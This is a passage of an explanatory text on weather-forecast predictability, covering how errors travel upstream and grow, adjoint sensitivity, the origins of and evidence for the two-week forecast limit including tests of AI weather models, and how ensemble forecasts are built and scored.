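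That would have spoiled a one-day forecast for much of the 1950 rectangle. Charney relied instead on experience with daily weather maps, which showed that most changes in the upper winds took place within a fairly narrow belt of latitude, so he assumed that nothing changed at the belt's northern and southern edges. In Phillips's reading, Charney accepted that Ertel was correct and that long waves could carry influence quickly, but judged from observations that this mattered little within a day. The forecasts did not need to be exact, and the fastest influences were too weak to ruin them.

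### The region of dependence after one, three, six and ten days

According to ECMWF's guide, influences typically travel downstream at 30 metres per second, about as fast as the winds in the upper troposphere, the top of the layer that contains most weather. The guide equates this to 30 degrees of longitude a day at 45° latitude, though the exact figure is 33. The speed agrees with the theoretical group velocity of Rossby waves. The table shows how far upstream a forecast reaches at this speed, using northern Italy (45°N, 10°E) as the example.

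| Lead time | Distance upstream | Longitude covered | Share of the way round the globe at 45°N | Upstream limit for northern Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2,600 km | 33° | 9% | the Atlantic west of Spain |
| 3 days | 7,800 km | 99° | 27% | Wisconsin |
| 6 days | 15,600 km | 198° | 55% | the Pacific near the date line |
| 10 days | 25,900 km | 330° | 92% | southern Russia |

By this measure, the 1950 strips were too narrow, because influence from the western edge could have travelled about twice their width in a day.

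Forecasters' experience fits the table. Persson (2011), in *User guide to ECMWF forecast products*, writes that a two-day forecast for Europe may depend on conditions over most of the North Atlantic, and a five-day forecast also on North America and the easternmost Pacific. When a three-day forecast for Europe fails, the error usually began over eastern North America; when a five-day forecast fails, it usually began over the west of the continent or the eastern North Pacific. In rare cases, forecasters have traced seven-day failures to errors even further away. Persson concludes that a poor forecast for Europe tomorrow does not mean the same run will be poor for Europe in five days, because the later weather depends on observations from somewhere else. These descriptions do not independently test ECMWF's speed, since both come from the same centre's experience with the same forecasts.

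The speed and direction in which influence travels also change with the weather. Influence typically travels at 40 degrees a day in the Southern Hemisphere, where fewer stationary systems block the westerlies. In winter, the flow towards Europe crosses the dense network of weather stations in the United States. In summer, it is slower and passes further north, over Alaska, Canada and Greenland, where there are few stations. When winds over Europe blow straight from the north or south, errors can arrive from the Arctic or Africa.

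### Errors that cross the map

The edges remain a problem for regional models, which many national weather services run in finer detail than is practical for a global model. These models now take their edge values from a global forecast instead of holding them fixed. In 2007 ECMWF supplied such values to its member states four times a day, for up to 78 hours ahead. Errors in the global forecast still enter the regional one through the edges. If a regional model covers an area 3,000 kilometres wide, influence moving at 30 metres per second reaches the centre from the upstream edge in 14 hours and crosses the whole area in 28. After little more than a day, the broad flow everywhere in the region depends on what entered from outside. The regional model can still add detail, such as the effects of hills and coasts.

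Forecasters have watched errors travel from single mistakes in the observations. In April 1991 ECMWF's system wrongly decoded a balloon sounding from a ship in the north-west Pacific, which made the 500-millibar height there 20 to 30 metres too high at the start of a six-day forecast. A second error, of the opposite sign, soon appeared over the western United States. A third formed further downstream and grew to more than 350 metres, over ten times the size of the original. A fourth accompanied a low-pressure system over north-west Europe that existed only in the forecast.

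Influence can also travel without growing much. On 28 August 2019 new observations led ECMWF to make large corrections to the winds over the American Midwest. The corrected forecast differed from the previous day's over eastern Canada two days later and over Europe five days later, but the differences hardly grew on the way. They moved roughly 100 degrees of longitude in five days, or 20 degrees a day, which is consistent with the slower summer flow. Such large corrections often occur near organised thunderstorms, because the model tends to underestimate how much air the storms pump into the upper atmosphere.

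To test whether a suspect observation caused a forecast to fail, forecasters can remove it and run the forecast again. ECMWF warns that an improvement is weaker evidence than it seems. Even a random change to an unusually bad forecast will more often improve it than worsen it, because most other possible forecasts would be better. Removing one observation can also change how the system uses the others.

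### Running a forecast backwards

Adjoint models give a more systematic way to find where a forecast's sensitivity lies. Trying out a small change at every point of the globe would take millions of forecasts. But as long as the changes stay small, the model responds to them almost linearly, so a small change x₀ in the starting state produces a later change

x(t) = M x₀,

where M is a very large table of numbers, or matrix, that depends on that day's weather. Suppose the forecaster cares about one quantity J, such as the pressure over Paris in two days. Its sensitivity to every number in the starting state is

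∂J/∂x₀ = Mᵀ ∂J/∂x(t),

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. The adjoint model carries out this multiplication by stepping backwards through the forecast, so a single backward run gives all the sensitivities at once.

In a toy example of the procedure, a band of latitude is divided into boxes, and each day any small disturbance moves one box east and doubles. To find what determines the disturbance in a given box two days from now, the calculation starts with a weight of 1 on that box and works backwards. One day back, the weight is 2 on the next box to the west. Two days back, at the present, it is 4 on the box beyond that, and every other box has a weight of zero. The location and size of the final weight show how far the influence travels and how much it grows.

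Since 1994 ECMWF has used this method to trace errors in short forecasts for the Northern Hemisphere back to their likely origins. The calculation starts from the forecast error observed after 48 hours. In that time, influence travelling at the typical speed covers about 5,200 kilometres. The calculation identifies where a small starting error would have had nearly the same effect as the real one. The real error is often close by, but it is sometimes in a less sensitive area, where a larger error was needed to have the same effect. The method assumes that the model is perfect and that errors grow linearly, and it leaves out errors in how the model represents thunderstorms and the heat and moisture rising from the surface.

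An adjoint map is therefore better at showing where sensitivity is greatest than where it ends. For longer lead times, ECMWF uses related mathematics to choose the small changes it makes to the starting conditions of its ensemble forecasts. The changes with the largest effect on Europe's forecast a week ahead are mostly in developing weather systems over North America and the North Pacific, about 7,000 to 15,000 kilometres upstream. This is within the 18,000 kilometres that influence can travel in a week at 30 metres per second. Bad forecasts often trace back to the same areas.

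### Upwards, downwards and around the globe

Rossby waves also carry influence vertically. Charney's formula gave a maximum of 4.5 kilometres a day, but Phillips found a mistake in it and put the correct figure at about 15. At that speed, a two-day forecast could depend on the air up to 30 kilometres, well into the stratosphere and about as high as weather balloons go, and a seven-day forecast on the air up to 100 kilometres. Yet by 1987 forecasters were producing useful forecasts five or six days ahead with hardly any data from above 30 kilometres.

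Phillips explains much of this by the winds themselves. In 1961 Charney and Philip Drazin showed that a Rossby wave can travel upwards only where the wind blows eastwards faster than the wave moves, but not too much faster. In summer the stratospheric winds blow westwards, which blocks stationary waves. Charts from 1972 fit this account. In January, winds high in the stratosphere and above reached about 100 metres per second and had broad waves in them, while in August the waves were much weaker. The stratosphere is therefore linked to the weather below mainly in winter. The 2026 edition of ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide* lists better stratospheric winds among the improvements to its forecasts for 16 to 42 days ahead. This suggests that the stratosphere matters most at those lead times, but does not establish the day from which it starts to matter.

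The same rule partly shields middle latitudes from the tropics, where the winds also tend to blow from the east. But over the central and western Pacific, the upper tropical winds often blow from the west, so waves can get through. In summer and autumn, tropical storms also sometimes move into the westerlies and bring errors with them.

There is also no exact forecast length at which the state of the land and sea begins to matter. The ground affects the temperature of the air above it from the first hours of a forecast. In 2007 ECMWF updated its estimates of soil temperature and moisture every six hours, inferring them from the air two metres above the ground because it had no routine soil measurements. The temperature of the sea surface usually changes little in a few days, so its present value is often enough for a short forecast. Over weeks and months, heat stored below the surface can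 change that temperature, so the forecast also depends on the ocean's interior. ECMWF's current system calculates the ocean and atmosphere together. Its seasonal forecasts extend up to 13 months ahead and predict departures from the usual conditions for the season instead of each day's weather.

The area a forecast depends on stops growing once it covers the globe. At 30 metres per second, influence takes about 11 days to travel around the globe at 45°N, and at the Southern Hemisphere's 40 degrees a day it takes nine. Phillips concluded that a ten-day forecast needs observations from the entire globe. Longer forecasts depend increasingly on finer detail within the same atmosphere. Errors in that detail spread to larger motions. This process, known as upscale error growth, is the usual explanation for a limit of about two weeks on forecasts of daily weather.

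## Where the two-week limit on weather forecasts comes from and whether it holds

Forecasters often say that nobody can predict the weather on a particular day more than about two weeks ahead. The figure has two separate origins. In 1966 a panel of meteorologists extrapolated it from how fast errors grew in a computer model. In 1969 Edward Lorenz of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology obtained a similar figure from a theory of how errors spread from small scales to larger ones. Only Lorenz's theory implies that better observations could never extend the limit much.

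### From a rounded number to two weeks

Lorenz came to the subject by accident. In 1961 he wanted to repeat part of a simulation of a very simple atmosphere, so he restarted the program with numbers from an earlier printout. The printout gave three decimal places, but the computer worked with six. The new run followed the old one at first, then drifted away, and during the second simulated month the two stopped resembling each other at all. By Lorenz's later account, the difference had doubled about every four days. At that rate, a rounding error of half a thousandth takes 11 doublings, or 44 days, to grow to about 1.

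In 1963 Lorenz published a system of only three equations that behaves in the same way, along with an argument about the real atmosphere. The weather stays within certain bounds, so it must eventually come close to a state it has been in before. If small differences stayed small, it would then closely repeat what it did the first time, and go on repeating it. Apart from the daily and yearly cycles, the weather does not repeat itself like this, so small differences must grow. Lorenz (1982) pointed out that this argument shows that the atmosphere is unstable but not how far ahead forecasts can reach, which depends on how fast the differences grow.

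The first widely accepted growth rate for forecast errors came from a US National Academy of Sciences panel, chaired by Jule Charney, that was considering a worldwide observing programme. The panel compared runs of several global models from slightly different starting states. In the model it thought most realistic, built by Yale Mintz and Akio Arakawa in Los Angeles, errors doubled in about five days. The panel put the limit on forecasts at "about two weeks in the winter and somewhat longer in the summer". *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces the famous two-week figure to the five-day doubling time.

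Other results in the panel's report were less consistent. In one set of runs, the Northern Hemisphere's weather became completely unpredictable after 19, 26 or 29 days, depending on the form of the initial disturbance. In a model by Joseph Smagorinsky, small errors grew slowly for a month and then began to double every six or seven days. The panel discounted the month of slow growth because the simulated weather was unrealistically regular during that time.

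A five-day doubling time gives a two-week limit only if the starting error is already about a seventh of the largest possible error, because an error that doubles every five days grows sevenfold in 14 days. Each halving of the starting error would add five days. The panel's two weeks was therefore a practical predictability limit, which depends on the quality of the observations.

### Motions of many sizes

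A storm system a thousand kilometres across contains clouds, and the clouds contain smaller eddies. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) traces the name "butterfly effect" to a 1972 talk in which Lorenz discussed such nested motions and asked whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Lorenz said that errors in the position and strength of a storm system double about every three days. Errors in individual clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies faster still.

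The talk drew on a technical paper, Lorenz (1969), *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*. The paper proposed that in some fluids, two nearly identical states become as different as two randomly chosen states within a finite time, which "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Chaos alone does not imply such a limit. In Lorenz's chaotic three-equation system of 1963, a forecaster can predict as far ahead as desired by measuring the starting state precisely enough.

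Lorenz illustrated the idea with 21 equations, one for the error in motions of each size. The largest motions were 40,000 kilometres long, about the distance around the Earth, and each size was half the one before, down to 38 metres. The error at a given size saturates, or stops growing, once it is as large as the motions themselves. The error in small motions saturated first, and the error in the largest saturated after 16.8 days.

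A calculation that the meteorologist Douglas Lilly introduced in 1972 shows how a finite limit can arise. Suppose that motions of wavenumber k, which is one divided by their size, have a typical speed v. An eddy of that size turns over in a time τ of about 1/(kv). Assume that an error needs roughly one turnover time to spread to motions twice as large. If the kinetic energy per unit of wavenumber falls off as k^(−p), the motions between k and 2k have an energy proportional to k^(1−p). Their speed is then proportional to k^((1−p)/2), which gives

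τ ∝ k^((p−3)/2).

In fully developed three-dimensional turbulence p is 5/3, so τ is proportional to k^(−2/3). Halving the size of the motions doubles k and multiplies τ by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. An error that starts in vanishingly small eddies reaches the largest motions, whose turnover time is τ₀, after

T = τ₀ (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = τ₀ / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 τ₀.

The five largest sizes account for 90% of this time. If Lorenz's 21 sizes followed the rule exactly, knowing every motion smaller than 38 metres would extend his 16.8-day limit by about a minute and a half.

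If p is 3, however, τ is the same at every size. Each halving adds another τ₀, so the sum grows without limit. Observing ever smaller motions always helps, as greater precision does in the pinball game.

Palmer gives a simpler version of the finite sum. He imagines a model that forecasts storm systems seven days ahead and supposes that each halving of its grid spacing adds half as much time as the previous one. The range in days is then 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + …, which approaches 14. If each term were 0.63 times the one before, the total would approach 19, so the 14-day total matches the traditional two weeks because Palmer chose a round number.

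Mathematicians have not yet proved whether the equations of fluid motion have a finite prediction limit, a question related to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize problems. In real air, viscosity smooths out eddies smaller than about a millimetre, so the series ends. Below that size the ordinary logarithmic rule applies again and greater precision does extend the forecast, but only by a fraction of a second for each tenfold reduction in the initial error.

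The atmosphere also does not have a single value of p. *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations* (Judt, 2018) notes that p is close to 3 for large weather systems and close to 5/3 for motions smaller than a few hundred kilometres. Suppose errors take the same time τ to cross each of four large sizes, from 6,400 down to 800 kilometres, and that each smaller size, starting at 400 kilometres, takes 0.63 times as long as the one above it. The smaller sizes together add τ(0.63 + 0.63² + …), or about 1.7τ, so the limit is about 5.7τ. It is still finite because the small motions contribute a finite amount, but an error spends about 70% of the time growing in the large ones.

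### Doubts about the 1969 figure

Shen, Pielke and Zeng (2024), in *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates*, argue that neither Lorenz nor Lilly established a two-week limit. Lorenz added up the intervals between the times at which errors saturate at successive scales, while Lilly added up eddy turnover times, but later writers treated the two series as the same. Shen and colleagues also rechecked Lorenz's numbers and could not find a constant ratio of 0.63 between successive intervals.

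They also show that the sum depends on how one divides the motions into sizes. Lorenz and Lilly doubled the wavenumber at each step. If it instead rises in equal steps (k, 2k, 3k and so on), Lilly's turnover times add up to

τ₀ (1 + 2^(−2/3) + 3^(−2/3) + …),

which is infinite. Taken literally, this would mean that an error needs a full turnover time to get from eddies 39.96 kilometres across to eddies 40 kilometres across, which is hard to believe. Doubling is more natural, but it too is an assumption about how errors spread. In some simulations errors grow at all sizes together instead of climbing from one to the next. The series makes a finite limit plausible, but it is a weak basis for any particular number of days.

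The 1969 model was crude. Its equations were linear, so it was not chaotic, and it left out friction and the temperature contrasts that feed storms in middle latitudes. The main objection, according to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows with many scales of motion*, is that Lorenz used equations for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for a spectrum with p = 5/3, even for large weather systems. Errors in the model doubled every two or three days, compared with five in the 1966 report, so it seems partly a coincidence that the two gave similar limits.

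Lorenz himself was cautious about the two-week limit. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* quotes his warning that the results "should not be regarded as the final word". Elsewhere he suggested a limit of "perhaps three weeks", and in the 1970s and 1980s he got about three weeks from versions of the 1969 model with less energy at certain scales.

### Simulations that start almost perfectly

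Later researchers estimated the limit with full weather models. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues distinguish the practical limit from the intrinsic limit, the lead time beyond which forecasts would fail even with a nearly perfect model and nearly perfect observations. They put the practical limit at about ten days, up from seven days 30 years earlier. Forecasters usually measure accuracy by the correlation between the forecast and observed departures from normal in the height of the 500-millibar pressure surface, and they call a forecast useful while this correlation is at least 0.6.

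To estimate the intrinsic limit, the team ran ECMWF's nine-kilometre model for 20 days from three dates in December 2015 and three in June 2016. For each date they made two ensembles, each a set of ten forecasts from slightly different starting states. The starting states differed by as much as the real uncertainty in ECMWF's analysis of the weather in the first ensemble, and by a tenth as much in the second. Forecasts in the first ensemble came to differ from one another as much as randomly chosen weather states do after 10 to 12 days, and those in the second after 14 or 15.

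One forecast, started on 24 December 2015, missed a cold spell that reached northern Europe 15 days later. A second run, which started with one of the tenth-size differences, also missed it and predicted extreme cold over most of the United States, where temperatures turned out to be normal or slightly above.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the growth of the error with the equation

dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε),

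where ε is the size of the error as a fraction of its maximum. The term aε describes the exponential growth of errors in large weather systems. The constant b stands for errors that come up from small motions such as thunderstorms, and it keeps adding error even when ε is zero. While ε is small, the time it takes to grow from ε₀ to ε₁ is

t = (1/a) ln[(aε₁ + b) / (aε₀ + b)].

When b is zero, this is the ordinary horizon formula, and t grows without limit as ε₀ approaches zero. When b is positive, t approaches a finite value instead, and reducing the initial error further barely increases t once aε₀ is much smaller than b.

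Cutting today's initial errors by about 20% would extend forecasts by roughly one day, cutting them by half would add two days, and cutting them by 90% would add three to five. The fitted curve implies that reducing ε to 10⁻¹⁰ would add only hours or minutes more. This is an extrapolation, because the team ran no simulations with errors that small and the equation assumes a finite limit.

The limit also depends on what is being forecast. In these simulations, motions smaller than 200 kilometres became unpredictable in less than three days, and those smaller than 1,000 kilometres in less than ten. Kieu (2024), in *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, notes that the two-week figure traditionally refers to the height at which air pressure falls to 500 millibars. The limit for rainfall at the scale of thunderstorms and storm clusters is one or two days.

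A thunderstorm can be only a few kilometres wide, so its growth is hard to simulate on a nine-kilometre grid. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran one pair of ten-day forecasts with a different model on a three-kilometre grid, and errors grew at about the same rate. In ECMWF's model, the errors first appeared where it was raining and spread throughout the middle latitudes within three days.

Judt used another model, with a grid spacing of about four kilometres and nearly 37 million cells. He compared a control run, beginning in October 2012, with three copies that he disturbed on different dates by randomly changing temperatures by about a hundredth of a degree. He followed the copies for 20, 15 and 10 days. For two days the errors grew mainly through thunderstorms and other small systems, much as Lorenz's theory predicts for p = 5/3. From then until about day 13 they grew with large weather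 systems, at a rate that did not depend on their size, as the theory predicts for p = 3. Judt put the average limit at two to three weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, cite later experiments of this kind. In one, which Judt published in 2020, errors levelled off after 17 days in middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics.

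The study with the widest range of initial errors is Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022), *The Transition from Practical to Intrinsic Predictability of Midlatitude Weather*. They took 12 real weather situations from a single year and ran each for 31 days with initial errors at 100%, 50%, 20%, 10% and 0.1% of today's. Reducing the errors extended the forecasts by four to five days in total, and nearly all of that gain came from the reduction to 10%. If errors grew at a constant rate, going from 10% to 0.1% would have gained twice as much time as going from 100% to 10%. The small gain below 10% is direct evidence for the flattening that Zhang and colleagues had extrapolated.

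Selz and colleagues used a model with a 40-kilometre grid, which was too coarse for individual thunderstorms, so the model represented them with a formula that included a random element. With a formula that had no random element, the forecasts lasted 5–10% longer, but only when the initial error was small. The exact limit therefore depends somewhat on how a model represents clouds.

Selz and colleagues found that, at today's level of error, growth from small motions is unimportant on average because the errors that already exist in large weather systems ruin the forecast first. Durran and Gingrich (2014) reached a similar conclusion for two winter storms, in which errors in the large-scale flow were the main source of error even in forecasts of fairly small features. The butterfly effect in Lorenz's sense would become the main obstacle only after observations had improved about tenfold.

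All these experiments compare a model with itself, so they measure the predictability of simulated weather. Several models with different grids give a limit of about two to three weeks. Their agreement is good evidence, but the models share much of the same physics. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that more detailed models could change the estimate, and they expect errors to grow faster in those models.

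### A 33-day forecast of weather that had already happened

AI weather models are neural networks trained on about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. A typical network takes the current state of the atmosphere and predicts the state 6 or 24 hours later. To forecast further ahead, it uses each prediction as its next input.

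Vonich and Hakim used a version of Google DeepMind's GraphCast with a one-degree grid to search for starting states from which forecasts would stay accurate for an unusually long time. They first ran a forecast from ERA5, the standard reanalysis, and compared it with the weather that followed. They then worked backwards through the network, much as an adjoint model does, to find how each number in the starting state had affected the error. They adjusted the starting state slightly and repeated the process many times. They fitted two days of weather at first, then lengthened the period three days at a time.

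They did this for 732 starting times in 2020, fitting 14 days of weather, and extended the fit to 32 days for 61 of them. The 14-day fits reduced the error at day ten by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. With the longer fits, the 500-millibar forecasts stayed useful, by the 0.6 standard, for 27.5 days and measurably better than the ordinary forecasts until day 33. A repeat of 12 cases with a different reanalysis gave similar results.

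No forecaster could have made these forecasts, because finding each starting state required knowing the next two to four weeks of weather. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and claim only that such states exist, but they still take the result as evidence about the atmosphere. They argue that if thunderstorms scrambled the large-scale weather within two weeks, no starting state in GraphCast, which does not represent individual thunderstorms, should be able to follow the real weather for a month.

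The result has another possible explanation. Vonich and Hakim found that GraphCast is itself chaotic, and that small differences between two of its forecasts double about once a day. At that rate, a difference grows a billionfold in 30 days, so an adjustment too small to matter at the start can steer the model's weather weeks later. Because the fitting procedure was given the real outcome, it could use this sensitivity to cancel errors from any source, including thunderstorms that nobody could have foreseen. It had roughly ten million values to adjust, which gave it plenty of freedom. The longer fits also needed extra numerical precision because they depended on ever finer adjustments.

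The procedure could not simply reproduce any weather it was given, since even ten times as many rounds of adjustment brought no appreciable improvement. Some of the corrections may also fix real errors in ERA5. On average they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and independent measurements suggest that ERA5 makes this circulation too weak. But adding the average correction to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2%. Nearly all the improvement came from adjustments specific to each date, which required knowing the weather that followed.

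Adjustments that merely compensate for GraphCast's faults should not help a different model, so trying them in one provides a partial test. Vonich and Hakim gave the 14-day states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. The states reduced its error at four days by 21% on average, compared with 62% in GraphCast, and made some forecasts worse. Pangu-Weather was at somewhat of a disadvantage because it could use only part of the adjusted data and needed it on a finer grid. Their earlier study of a single heatwave in 2021 had found similar gains in both models, but the larger sample did not. The 21% reduction suggests that part of each fitted state was a genuine improvement, but it does not show that the atmosphere is predictable for a month.

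Vonich and Hakim think small-scale errors may affect the large-scale flow only weakly. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) offers some theoretical precedent, arguing that interactions among many motions can make the large ones more predictable. But that argument uses equations for two-dimensional flow, and the simulated errors begin in thunderstorms, which are strongly three-dimensional.

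### The missing butterfly effect in AI models

In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig tested whether tiny errors grow in Pangu-Weather as they do in a physics-based model. They took a realistic difference between two starting states and divided it by 1,000. In the physics-based model, the reduced difference grew very quickly, starting in the smallest motions, as Palmer describes. Pangu-Weather did not show this rapid growth. Selz later reported the same of GraphCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, and concluded that these models "incorrectly suggest infinite predictability".

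The models are still chaotic, since small differences grow exponentially in them. But the growth rate does not rise as the differences get smaller, so each tenfold reduction in the starting error extends the forecast by about the same amount of time. The atmosphere would behave this way if p were 3 at every size.

Palmer attributes this to the training data, which contain no examples of the effect. Observations are too sparse to determine the smallest motions in a reanalysis, so errors in those motions start out almost as large as they can get, and no example shows them growing from nothing. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a broader cause, which is that the training data are coarse-grained and leave out small motions, fast changes and some variables altogether. The network learns the average effect of the missing motions on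 the large ones but not the missing motions themselves, so it doesn't reproduce the rapid growth of their errors.

They tested this on a much simpler system that Lorenz devised in 1996, with eight slow variables representing large-scale weather and 256 fast ones representing small-scale processes. Because the system's equations are known, the researchers could control exactly what data each network received. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well and lacked the butterfly effect. Networks of the same design given all the variables at every step showed rapid growth of tiny errors, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times less accurate. In the networks given only the slow variables, the Lyapunov exponent of those variables was about an eighth of the true value.

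This is strong evidence, at least for the simple system, that the training data is the cause, because the networks had the same design and training objective and differed only in their data. It also counts against the view that the problem comes from how reanalyses blend observations with a model, since the simple system involves no observations. The team also trained networks on simulations from a simplified global climate model, which involve no observations either, and these networks lacked the effect.

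For real weather, the team used the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which advance 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. When they ran the one-hour version continuously, tiny differences grew fast, first in the smallest motions and then in larger ones, somewhat as in a physics-based model. But its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version.

The lower accuracy may also arise because the one-hour network has to run 24 times to cover a day, which gives its own mistakes more chances to build up. Kieu also found, with a simpler network, that one large step gives better forecasts than many small ones. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim to have found the real butterfly effect in Pangu-Weather. Unlike in physics-based models, the fastest early growth did not always occur where it was raining, and the one-hour version produced small-scale variation that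 is barely present in ERA5.

They also trained networks to predict the past. Running the equations of the atmosphere backwards fails almost at once, because friction, which normally damps small motions, then amplifies them. Yet a network trained on ERA5 could usefully reconstruct the weather 6.5 days back, while forecasts were useful 9.1 days ahead. The system it learned must therefore be smoother and closer to reversible than the real atmosphere.

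Most of these tests used networks that give a single forecast. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four newer models designed to produce ensembles: GenCast, FourCastNet 3, ECMWF's AIFS-ENS and an ensemble version of NeuralGCM. It compared 50 five-day forecasts from each with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. In all four, errors spread to larger scales over time, as they should, but Chen and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors.

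That conclusion rests mainly on one model. At a wavelength of about 400 kilometres, the other three began with errors already near their maximum, so rapid growth could not appear. The errors in the NeuralGCM ensemble began less than a tenth as large as those in ECMWF's ensemble and shrank over the first few hours. This may be because NeuralGCM has a coarse grid and filters out the finest waves it can represent. All the forecasts also started from a single date in June 2021.

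An AI model without rapid small-scale error growth will appear to have no intrinsic forecast limit, so it is poor evidence about the atmosphere's limit. The missing growth is a property of the models and does not show that real thunderstorms are harmless to long forecasts. The models' good performance over ten days does not show this either, because at today's level of error, large-scale errors would dominate whether or not small-scale errors grew rapidly.

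Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone can find starting states like theirs from observations made before a forecast begins. If someone could, those states would give the longest credible forecasts of real weather. If the daily forecasts were still useful well beyond three weeks, the limit found in the physics-based simulations would be wrong.

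## How ensemble forecasts measure the loss of predictability

A weather service never knows the exact error in its starting state, but it has a good estimate of how large the error could be. In an ensemble forecast, it uses that estimate to choose different starting states that all fit the observations, runs the model from each, and measures how fast the runs separate. Laskar and Gastineau did much the same with the planets, but nobody can check their results for billions of years. A weather service can check each ensemble within about two weeks, and after thousands of them it knows how reliable the method is.

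### From equations for probability to a sample of forecasts

In 1969 the American meteorologist Edward Epstein proposed that forecasters predict probabilities directly. His equations predicted the average of each variable, its variance, and its covariance with every other variable. A model with N variables has about N²/2 covariances, so a model with a million variables would have to predict 500 billion of them.

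Cecil Leith suggested a cheaper method in 1974, which was to run a handful of ordinary forecasts from randomly varied starting states. Suppose that the forecasts and the real weather all behave like random draws from one distribution with variance σ². The average of M forecasts then has an expected squared error of

σ²(1 + 1/M).

Once predictability is lost, the expected squared error of the ensemble average is 2σ² for a single forecast, 1.125σ² for eight, and σ² for an unlimited number, where σ² is the climatological variance. Leith concluded that about eight forecasts were enough to estimate the average well. Estimating the chance of a rare event takes more. If a storm has a 2% chance of happening, 85% of eight-member ensembles and 36% of 50-member ensembles will contain no storm.

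ECMWF and the US National Meteorological Center both began running ensembles routinely in late 1992.

### Building an ensemble

Forecasters first estimate the present state by data assimilation, which corrects a recent short forecast with new observations. ECMWF's physics-based system takes in about 60 million observations a day, according to ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). To estimate how uncertain the result is, ECMWF repeats the assimilation many times, each time randomly altering the observations within their margins of error. It uses the differences between the results as starting perturbations for the ensemble. ECMWF's *Ensemble of Data Assimilations (EDA)* explains that these perturbations cover the globe fairly evenly and reflect where observations are sparse or inaccurate, but grow too little during the forecast.

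ECMWF therefore adds singular vectors, the perturbations that grow most over a fixed period, in this case 48 hours. Let M be the matrix that turns a small change now into the change two days later, as in the adjoint calculation. The singular vectors v satisfy

MᵀM v = s² v,

where s is the factor by which each one grows. In a toy system with two quantities, x and y, suppose that y stays constant while x increases by 3y every two days. A change of 1 in x alone stays at 1. A change of 1 in y alone becomes a change of 3 in x and 1 in y, which has a combined size of √10, or about 3.2. The fastest-growing mixture, about 0.3 of x and 0.96 of y, grows by a factor of 3.3. Over longer periods differences in this system grow only in proportion to time, so its Lyapunov exponent is zero. A forecast can thus lose accuracy quickly through growth that the exponent misses.

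The US service instead chose bred vectors. Its forecasters ran the model with and without a small disturbance and repeatedly rescaled the difference between the two runs. Lyapunov exponents are estimated in the same way, but the forecasters kept the pattern of the difference as well as its growth. Bred vectors show which disturbances have been growing over the last few days, whereas singular vectors show which could grow most over the next two days.

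Either choice is meant to avoid a problem that ECMWF's *IFS Documentation Cy28r1* describes. With too few random perturbations, a small spread could mean that the weather is unusually predictable or that the perturbations missed the directions in which the real error is growing.

The model's equations also add errors. For example, the formulas that represent individual clouds contain numbers that nobody knows exactly. Since November 2024 ECMWF has varied these numbers at random in each member. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that this improved forecasts of temperature and wind near the ground, but that some members began to produce rather extreme winds. ECMWF reduced the variation in these winds in May 2026.

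ECMWF runs 50 perturbed members and one unperturbed control forecast for 15 days on a nine-kilometre grid. The simplest way to estimate the probability of an event is to count the members in which it occurs. If 15 of the 50 perturbed members have more than 10 millimetres of rain in Milan on Friday, the forecast probability is 30%.

### Scoring an ensemble

Suppose five members predict 14, 16, 17, 18 and 20°C for tomorrow at noon, and the thermometer then reads 19. Their mean is 17, so its error is 2 degrees. The spread, which is the members' standard deviation, is √[(9 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 9)/5], also 2 degrees.

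One such match could be luck. Forecasters compare the spread with the root-mean-square error of the mean over many forecasts. If the spread is 2 degrees on six days and the mean is wrong by 2, 3, −3, 1, −1 and 0 degrees, the average squared error is 24/6 = 4, and its root is again 2. (Strictly, with only five members the error should be 22% larger than the spread. With 50 members the correction is 2%.)

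An ensemble is reliable if events happen as often as it predicts. Out of 200 days with a 30% forecast of rain, about 60 should be wet. A forecast that gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is also reliable, but it can't show whether Tuesday is more likely to be wet than Wednesday. A good score therefore has to reward forecasts for being specific as well as reliable.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does this. At each temperature it takes the share of members at or below that temperature and compares it with the right answer, which is 0 below the observed value and 1 from there upwards. It squares the difference and adds up the results over all temperatures. For the five members above:

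| Range | Share of members | Right answer | Squared difference × width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16°C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 16–17°C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 17–18°C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 18–19°C | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 19–20°C | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |

The total is 1.28 degrees, and lower is better. The members' average distance from the observation (2.4) minus half of their average distance from one another (half is 1.12) gives the same number. For a single forecast, the CRPS is the size of the error, so a forecast of 17 would have scored 2.

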